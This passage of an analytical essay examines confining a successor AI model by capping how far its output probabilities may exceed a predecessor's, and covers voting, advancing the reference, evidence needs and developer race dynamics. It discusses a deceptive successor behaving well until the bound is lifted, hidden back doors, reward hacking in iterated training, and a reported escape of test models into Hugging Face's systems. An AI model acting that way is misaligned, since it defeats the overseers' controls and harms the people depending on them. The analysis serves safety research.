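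The table compares a constant failure rate with the kind of curve METR fits, for a predecessor with a 2.7-hour horizon and a successor with a 27-hour horizon. The fitted curve assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Ratio needed | Success on a METR-style curve | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% → 97% | 1.3 | 70% → 94% | 1.3 |
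| 8 hours | 13% → 81% | 6.3 | 28% → 74% | 2.6 |
| 27 hours | 0.1% → 50% | 512 | 12% → 50% | 4.1 |

The fitted curve seems much more favourable to confinement, but its 12% is an average over many tasks, which may include some that the predecessor never solves under any cap.

Ord later abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly easy ones.

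Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that models make both slips and systematic errors. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

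Zhao also cites an analysis of how much the horizon shrinks when four runs in a row have to succeed. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and failures came at a constant rate, and it would stay the same if each task either always succeeded or always failed. It was actually about 2.3 times shorter, so a confined system could easily remove some of the failures, but not all.

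### What the predecessor can do alone

The predecessor can also remove many of its own mistakes, so not all of this improvement should count in the successor's favour. In *majority voting*, a model answers the same question several times and a program returns the most common answer. If the predecessor gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right 99.97% of the time. With voting at every step, the predecessor completes the 100-step task 97% of the time and the 1,000-step task 74% of the time, compared with 90% and 37% for the successor. This takes three times the predecessor's usual computation.

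Voting also has a safety advantage over a ratio cap. If the predecessor takes an action with probability P, that action wins at least two of three votes with probability 3P² − 2P³. This is lower than P whenever P is below one half, so voting makes an action more common only if the predecessor already takes it more than half the time. If the program abstains when all three answers differ, an action that the predecessor would take once in a million times wins about three votes in a trillion.

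*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that used voting to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. It asked a language model for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer won the vote. Without voting, a model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish the puzzle about once in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ attempts. No useful ratio cap on the whole task would let a successor match what voting achieved. But the puzzle is ideal for voting, because the answers are short and easy to compare.

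Retries work equally well where a program can check the result. If a program catches every wrong step and the predecessor retries it once, each step is right 99.99% of the time, and the 1,000-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

#### When voting fails

Voting can't correct a systematic error. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that with enough votes, the winner is always the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose the predecessor gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Voting over many samples would bring its success rate close to zero, while a cap of 2.5 would let a successor that recognised the right answer give it every time.

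This happens often on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a majority vote over 64 answers lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Two methods that use only a few answers to decide whether to vote did not prevent these losses.

Voting also helps less when mistakes are correlated. It has raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that the benefit disappears if every attempt fails in the same way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, and the number of problems on which varied answers could make any difference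 fell by a factor of 2.7. A predecessor that reasons well may therefore leave fewer slips for voting or a successor to correct.

Sinha and colleagues made the most direct comparison between voting and a larger model. They had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 vote on each running total, using as many tokens as it would have needed to write out its reasoning. Voting helped only slightly, and the model remained less reliable than a larger one. Writing out the reasoning helped the same small model much more, so a developer should try that before using the successor. MAKER may have done better with votes because each call handled a single move, while the Gemma model's earlier mistakes stayed in its context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only the most recent turns also made it more reliable.

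The successor therefore adds the most on steps that no program can check and where the right answer is fairly common among the predecessor's answers, but not the most common. For example, a predecessor looking for the cause of a software fault might blame the wrong component 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Taking a vote over more of its answers would select the wrong component more consistently, while a successor could choose the right one every time under a cap of about 3.3. A task with five such decisions would need a cap of about 400.

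## Can the bound move forward with each generation?

A task that the cap rules out today may become possible in a later generation. The developer can put the confined system into use, watch how it behaves and, if its record is good, make it the reference for the next model. Suppose the original predecessor solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the developer sets a cap of 100 at each generation. The first confined system solves the problem at most once in 10,000 attempts and the second at most once in a hundred, but the third can solve it every time. If the first successor could already have solved the problem without the cap, users get that ability two generations late.

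### How the original guarantee runs out

Harm can grow at the same pace. If the original predecessor's harm rate is ε and each generation has a cap of k, the harm rate after m generations is only guaranteed to be at most kᵐε. If ε is one in a billion and k is 100, the limit is one in ten million for the first generation, one in 100,000 for the second, one in a thousand for the third and one in ten for the fourth, and there is no limit for the fifth because kᵐε is then greater than one.

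Four successive caps of 100 give the same guarantee as a single cap of 100 million, so stages add no safety by themselves. But they let the developer collect new evidence about each system before loosening the bound again.

### How much evidence does each step need?

If a system causes harm with probability h on each use, the chance of N harmless uses in a row is (1 − h)^N, which falls to 5% when h is about 3/N. After N harmless uses, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate in similar use is below about 3/N. If the next system has a cap of k and the developer tolerates a harm rate of τ, the reference needs at least 3k/τ harmless uses.

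| Cap for the next system | Uses needed to tolerate 1 in 10,000 | Uses needed to tolerate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 100 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 3 billion |

A service that handles a million requests a day would take 300 days to collect 300 million, which is a long time to wait if competitors aren't waiting.

Small steps need less evidence in total. Suppose the developer wants to allow a millionfold increase over the original predecessor and tolerates a harm rate of one in a million. Two steps capped at 1,000 need 6 billion harmless uses, three capped at 100 need 900 million, and six capped at 10 need 180 million. The developer can advance the reference several times around the same successor, without waiting for new models. But each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so over six steps the chance of at least one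 wrong limit can reach 26%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many uses at each step.

Evidence from use is also narrower than the guarantee it replaces, because it includes only the harms that somebody noticed. If the system hid back doors in programs and nobody found them, those uses would be recorded as harmless.

For disasters that must never happen, a record of harmless use provides almost no assurance after one or two steps. Suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance of one such disaster over a system's whole period of use. With a cap of 10, the predecessor needs 3,000 harmless uses for every use of the next system. A predecessor with 3 billion harmless uses could therefore support a million uses of the first confined system. If all of those were harmless, they would support only about 330 uses of the second.

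The developer would need other evidence about the risk of disaster. One option is to run the confined system on realistic requests, withhold its replies and check them for harm, although someone still has to recognise a harmful reply. Another is to show that the system lacks the ability to cause the disaster, but this gets harder each time the developer advances the reference, because the purpose of advancing it is to allow more ability.

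### Which model should become the next reference?

The record comes from the confined system, so the developer should promote that system as the next reference, not the successor on its own. Suppose the predecessor causes a harm once in a billion attempts and the successor alone would cause it half the time. With a cap of 100, the confined system causes it at most once in ten million attempts, so a million uses would pass without harm at least 90% of the time. If the developer then promoted the unconfined successor on that record, the next reference would have a harm rate of 50%, and even a cap of 2 would allow the harm every time.

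When the successor writes the drafts and the program rejects some of them, the developer can at least study the rejected ones to see what the successor would have done without the bound. But a deceptive successor could write harmless drafts until the developer lifted the bound.

Promoting the confined system is awkward because it consists of at least two models and a rule for combining them. With best-of-100, each answer takes 100 drafts from the original predecessor. If the next generation chooses among 100 of those answers, the original predecessor has to write 10,000 drafts for each final answer, and by the fourth generation 100 million.

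Direct generation takes less computation because the earlier models only have to score each new reply. The program can use the smaller of S(y) and k × P(y) as a safe underestimate of the confined system's probability of giving the reply. However, the new model's replies must then be reasonably likely under every earlier model, so differences in style would cause more rejections.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated filtering. The student would be a single, fast model, but it would only imitate the confined system, so it would need its own track record.

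### Moving the reference during training

Developers already advance the reference model during reinforcement learning, mainly to help the model learn. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions. They used a small KL penalty to keep training stable. As the model moved away from its starting point, the penalty came to dominate the training objective and the updates shrank. So from time to time they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving.

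When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, the model's programming score dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings improved its scores again. Over the whole project, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains can't all be attributed to the resets, because the researchers also changed the training data, the rewards and the number of attempts per problem. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates updates.

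The Chinese company DeepSeek used a more regular schedule, replacing the reference every 400 steps while training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it does not report a comparison without these replacements. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a moving reference for a model that earns more reward for shorter reasoning. Without small, gradual updates, such a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

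#### Does the route matter?

Ackermann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They first showed that, in theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. If each round of training reaches its best possible result, five rounds with resets produce the same model as one round with a fifth of the penalty. The kᵐ rule is the equivalent result for caps.

In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise forum posts beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. Resets also helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third. Neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened gradually did as well. Ackermann and colleagues think the stages led training towards solutions for which the reward model was more accurate. On a second set of tasks, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for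 one model and worse for the other two.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason why the route might matter. With a fixed reference, the model can improve much only if the penalty is weak. But under a weak penalty, the probability of the best answers can fall almost to zero while the average reward rises, and training then takes an extremely long time to recover. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty, which keeps the change in each round small, and the improvements accumulate over rounds. For example, if each round multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.7), a success rate of one in a thousand passes 50% after seven rounds and reaches about 96% after ten.

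For a simplified kind of model, one such method provably keeps every probability within a factor of about 3,000 of the reference's during each round. This bound is enough to keep training stable, but over ten rounds the changes could compound to a factor of more than 10³⁴.

These experiments suggest that a gradual route can lead to a better model even when the formal limit is the same, but they measured the quality of answers, not rare harms.

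#### When mistakes carry over

A gradual route can also preserve mistakes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds. Before each round, they collected new preferences from a larger model, used in place of human judges, and trained a new reward model on them. They then either restarted from the original language model or continued from the latest one.

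Restarting from the initial model each round was the most reliable method. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, it learned to exploit the reward model's errors in the early rounds and never recovered, even though the reward models were improving. A compromise between the initial and latest models improved steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues accept that restarting limits how far the model can improve. The most effective change was to keep all the preference data from earlier rounds, so a developer may do better to carry forward that data than the latest model.

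Different penalty strengths may partly explain why continuing failed here while resets helped Ackermann and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, while the summarising experiments with resets tried weights of 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison is rough because the reward scales differ, but it makes sense to advance the reference only in small steps and before the model has learned bad behaviour.

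### Feeding a model's outputs back into its training

A forum post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, analyses a more direct way to let normal behaviour improve. The developer first trains a model to imitate people doing a task, then prompts it for attempts that would earn a high reward and adds these to the training data. If the target is always the top 5% of recent attempts, it rises as the attempts improve. The model is then a quantilizer whose trusted distribution keeps moving.

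In the post's hopeful scenario, new behaviour becomes common only slowly because it is unusual in the training data at first. People could then spot the first clumsy attempts at deception and give them a low reward before the model came to treat deception as normal. After enough rounds, however, deception or cheating could look both normal and highly rewarded. Good and bad behaviour might also be so similar that the bad kind appears suddenly.

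One suggested safeguard is to draw at least half of the training data from the original human examples. This would keep human behaviour common, but it wouldn't limit any new behaviour, which could fill the other half.

#### How quickly could bad behaviour spread?

A critic in the comments argued that cheating successfully once could change the model's behaviour immediately. Suppose rewards have always been around 100, and then one attempt exploits a fault and earns 10,000. The model might infer that much higher rewards are possible and act to get them from then on.

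The author replied that this was a misunderstanding of the method. The program keeps a store of, say, 10,000 past attempts and calculates the target from them. The top 5% would contain 500 attempts, of which 499 would be ordinary, so a model that always cheated would imitate them very badly.

The reply seems right for a model that imitates accurately, but it provides only a short delay. Keeping the top 5% caps the ratio at 20. If each round replaces all 10,000 attempts, one case of cheating becomes about 20 after one round, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. People would have two rounds to notice the cheating while it was still uncommon.

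### Is a gradual path a safe one?

In a discussion with Jermyn about the deceptive biologist, a commenter suggested asking a model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, while letting its standard of fairly good work rise over time. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating a human to imitating a dangerous AI, and was better than asking for superhuman work directly. But Jermyn didn't find it very comforting, because a continuous path could plausibly lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

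The case for gradual steps is stronger with a ratio cap than with feedback training alone. Suppose the developer has enough evidence to limit an unseen harm to one in a million uses at the next step. With a million uses a day, a harm at that rate would happen about once a day, so the developer would probably discover it within the first week. If the harm is recognisable and reversible, the developer can return to the previous reference.

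But records of ordinary use provide no evidence about how a model will behave in a new kind of emergency. The limit on the harm rate in that emergency is still kᵐε, where ε is the original predecessor's harm rate there. Each successor in a deceptive series could raise the harm rate in that emergency by the full factor of 100 while behaving perfectly everywhere else.

The developer could add a permanent cap relative to the original predecessor, such as a factor of 10,000 across all generations. That would limit both the hidden harm and progress. The problem that the original predecessor solved once in a million attempts would stay at a success rate of 1% or less, however many generations followed.

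The developer might do better to advance the reference only for requests whose results are easy to check, such as short programs, and keep the original reference for everything else. This would require a reliable way to sort requests, because an emergency that looked like a routine programming job would get the looser bound.

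## Would competition make developers loosen the bound?

A developer who spends 300 days gathering evidence before advancing the reference may lose customers to a rival who doesn't wait. The rival gains the usefulness that the bound removes, so a bound is more likely to last if it removes little usefulness.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each earn $5 billion a year while both confine their new models. If only one drops the bound, it takes $g billion a year from the other because its product is better. Each unconfined model also costs each developer $h billion in expected harm, perhaps through an accident that turns the public against AI. The table gives one developer's earnings in billions of dollars.

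| | Rival confines | Rival drops the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confines | 5 | 5 − g − h |
| Developer drops the bound | 5 + g − h | 5 − 2h |

Dropping the bound changes a developer's earnings by g − h in both columns, so if h is less than g, each developer earns more without the bound, whatever the other does. But once both have dropped it, their advantages cancel out and each earns 5 − 2h. With g at 2 and h at 1, a lone unconfined developer earns 6 and its rival earns 2, while two unconfined developers earn 3 each instead of 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

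The bound is more stable when g is smaller. If a better method of confinement reduced g to 0.5 and h stayed at 1, neither developer would gain by dropping the bound, even if the other already had.

The game leaves out the extra amount v that an unconfined model might earn its developer from work no confined system could do. If v were more than 2h, both developers would prefer a world without bounds. The public might not, because h includes only harm to the developers.

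### How far behind would a confined developer fall?

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, a model a year behind the best can only do tasks about a tenth as long. Turning this lag into a value for g requires a rule for how customers divide between the companies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a simple one, in which two teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed of development. The table applies this rule to task length, with a total benefit of 10. The last column assumes that each company is worth 100, or twenty years' earnings, and that the harm is a disaster that bankrupts both.

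| Lag | Rival's advantage in task length | g | Yearly chance of ruin at which h equals g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 10 times | 4.1 | 4.1% |

With a lag of a year, a self-interested developer would keep the bound only if it thought that one unconfined model had more than a 4% chance each year of destroying the company. The rule for dividing customers is crude, since someone who wants a contract translated will hardly care about 27-hour programming tasks. But a system that lagged by a full year could fall behind most of its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining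 Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

#### Why the lag may be shorter or longer

A confined system should lag less than its predecessor does, because a ratio cap lets it succeed more often. The next table shows the maximum increase in the length of task it could complete half the time, and how many months of progress that increase represents. The table uses the same two assumptions as before about how success falls with task length.

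| Ratio cap | Constant failure rate | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times longer (3.6 months) | 3.6 times longer (6.6 months) |
| 4 | 3 times longer (5.7 months) | 9.6 times longer (11.7 months) |
| 10 | 4.3 times longer (7.6 months) | 30 times longer (17.8 months) |

With a year-old predecessor and a cap of 4, the confined system would almost keep up on the METR-style curve, but would be about six months behind if the failure rate were constant. The METR-style curve is probably too favourable because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

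On some tasks the confined model would lag as far behind the best models as its predecessor does. This happens when the predecessor almost never finds the answer, or when the two models write so differently that most requests go back to the predecessor. Waiting for evidence adds to the lag. If a predecessor is a year old when the developer starts a 300-day wait, it will be almost 22 months old when the wait ends, and the best models could by then do tasks about 67 times as long as those the predecessor can do.

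Confining the models that a company uses for its own research could be a greater disadvantage, because slower research delays every later model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) studied a rule under which a company waits before using each new model for AI research. Bostock also wrote the 2024 proposal to limit KL divergence. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is more than twice the wait, but Gould and Bostock consider it small and say this is because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. A company that confined its research models to a recent predecessor's behaviour might therefore lose months rather than years.

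### What models of AI races predict

Most formal models of AI races share the two-developer game's assumption that safety reduces performance. The best known is by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In this model, any number of developers each choose a level of safety. More safety means slower progress, and the fastest developer wins. If the winner was unsafe, there is a risk of disaster. Each developer has a reason to cut safety, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. This pressure is weaker if losing is not much worse than winning, because a developer may then prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster.

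Models of competition differ on who suffers the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and more expensive, and the risk falls only on those who choose unsafe development. If the harm in the two-developer game likewise fell only on the developer who dropped the bound, each developer would still gain by dropping it whenever h was less than g. But two unconfined developers would each lose h instead of 2h.

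A developer who adopted the bound while ahead might drop it after losing the lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified two-player race, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while the level of AI that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. Going faster carries no direct penalty. Under some conditions, if both firms start at that safe level, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down. However, the equilibrium in which both race can persist even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms' top speed. Collecting evidence faster, so that the reference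 can advance sooner, would likewise make developers less tempted to drop the bound, but some temptation could remain.

Models of AI races seem to give conflicting results about secrecy. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), early work found that developers who know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety, which makes disaster more likely. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back. The results probably differ because the early model covers a single contest, while the later one covers a race that continues over time. Developers in a continuing race can respond to a broken agreement only if they notice it. For confinement, it might be best for rivals to see each other's caps without seeing how capable each other's successors are.

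*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. This makes the bound harder to maintain, because it has to hold among several developers in at least two countries.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computation could help or hurt, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computation. A confined system can use more computation to write more drafts and choose among them, but its success rate can never exceed kp. An unconfined model doesn't have this limit, so past a certain point cheaper computation would increase g.

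*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful. It considers two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. Whether it does depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. The moratorium corresponds to h rising above g in the two-developer game.

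Many of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its players are also identical and that neither can choose how fast safety improves. A developer who invented a form of confinement that sacrificed less usefulness would change the rate of safety improvement, which such a model holds fixed.

### What developers promise about their rivals

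Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company abandoned that approach because, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

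According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, some of those recommendations were unilateral commitments in the earlier version. Anthropic still promises certain protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

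An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct matters:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
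- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The last commitment could help a ratio cap spread if one company showed that the cap reduced usefulness only slightly. The other two resemble a conditional strategy in the two-developer game, where each developer confines its new model as long as the other does. If both could see each other's choices immediately, dropping the bound would lead to a payoff of 5 − 2h rather than 5 + g − h, so neither would have a reason to drop it. But Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one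 of these situations applies.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default, but in April 2025 it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A similar clause for a ratio cap would let a company raise its cap from 10 to 100 after a rival dropped its own, but presumably not remove it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework that contains its clause (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

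A developer can also believe that its own lead makes the world safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by arguing that stopping unilaterally is a mistake if a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and only 60% in anyone else's. The argument is consistent, but several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and each would then have a reason to drop its bound for the public's benefit.

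### What developers have given up so far

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

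Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial given how close the companies are. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project forecasters' median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which they suspect is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because research does. They expect the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

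Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one group of models and would have spent the time on other work anyway.

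OpenAI has also made sacrifices, although after an accident. During internal tests, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases the amount of computation it uses by about 20%.

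None of these measures limits how far a new model's outputs may depart from its predecessor's, as the bound discussed here would. The 14-day wait comes closest, because Anthropic's capabilities researchers have to use older models until it ends. These cases show that leading companies will sometimes give up days or weeks of progress and use a fifth more computation, but they are not evidence that a company would accept a lag of six months or a year.

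### What could keep the bound in place

A law that applied to every competitor would change the payoffs directly. Suppose g is 2, h is 1, and regulators discover one in four unconfined models. A fine of 4 would then remove the advantage of dropping the bound, because the expected fine would be 1, which equals g − h. Liability after an accident works similarly for harms a company can pay for. It does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, so for those harms a regulator would have to check the bound in advance.

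A ratio cap is relatively easy to check. An auditor with access to both models could rerun the program's test on a sample of logged replies and see whether each one should have been allowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and evaluators inside the companies with employee-level access. It doesn't mention ratio caps, but those evaluators could check one.

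Some in the industry also want common rules. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports joint action by developers together with government measures that change their incentives.

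Customers could provide some of the pressure. A bank might pay more for a system with an audited limit on rare failures, and each such payment would reduce g. Amodei describes a related "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, and he has sometimes seen the same effect with customers. This account comes from the head of the company that benefits, and he accepts that competition also pushes standards down.

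The developer could also use the bound only where errors are serious. Suppose that such uses account for a tenth of the business but 80% of the expected harm. With g at 2 and h at 1 overall, bounding those uses would lose the developer 0.2 in business and avoid 0.8 in harm, so the developer would keep the bound there even if no rival did. This works only for harms that the developer can locate in advance, and a deceptive successor could do its damage in the other nine-tenths of the business.

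### How the bound could slip

A bound set by a single number is easy to loosen gradually. If a developer under pressure raised the cap by 10% a month, the cap would double in just over seven months and be about 97 times as high after four years. Each increase could pass a test like OpenAI's, which is whether an adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk. The developer could also loosen the bound without changing k, by adopting a more optimistic estimate of ε or advancing the reference early.

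Written policies change often, even without a crisis. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as letting the trust that helps oversee the company request external reviews. Others are harder to classify. For example, the latest version requires the company to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, while the previous one included all staff with regular clearance. People would easily notice a published cap rising from 10 to 11, but they might not notice if a developer accepted a slightly weaker "strong argument" for safety.

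Unconfined use inside a company is much harder to see, and the successor may be most useful there. A company could sell only confined systems while its own researchers used the successor freely to build the next model. External rules may miss this. In a compliance framework from May 2026, OpenAI applies its processes to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases".

Even developers that want to cooperate will be tempted to cheat if cheating takes a long time to discover. Suppose the two developers play the game every month, count each month's earnings as worth 90% of the previous month's, and drop the bound permanently once they catch the other cheating. With g at 2 and h at 1, cheating earns more than cooperating if it stays secret for at least 11 months, and raising g to 4 shortens that to five months.

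Anthropic has said that an industry-wide pause would need a credible way for the leading labs to show that they had slowed down (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check which model its researchers are using. Under a shared bound, every competitor would have to admit embedded evaluators too.
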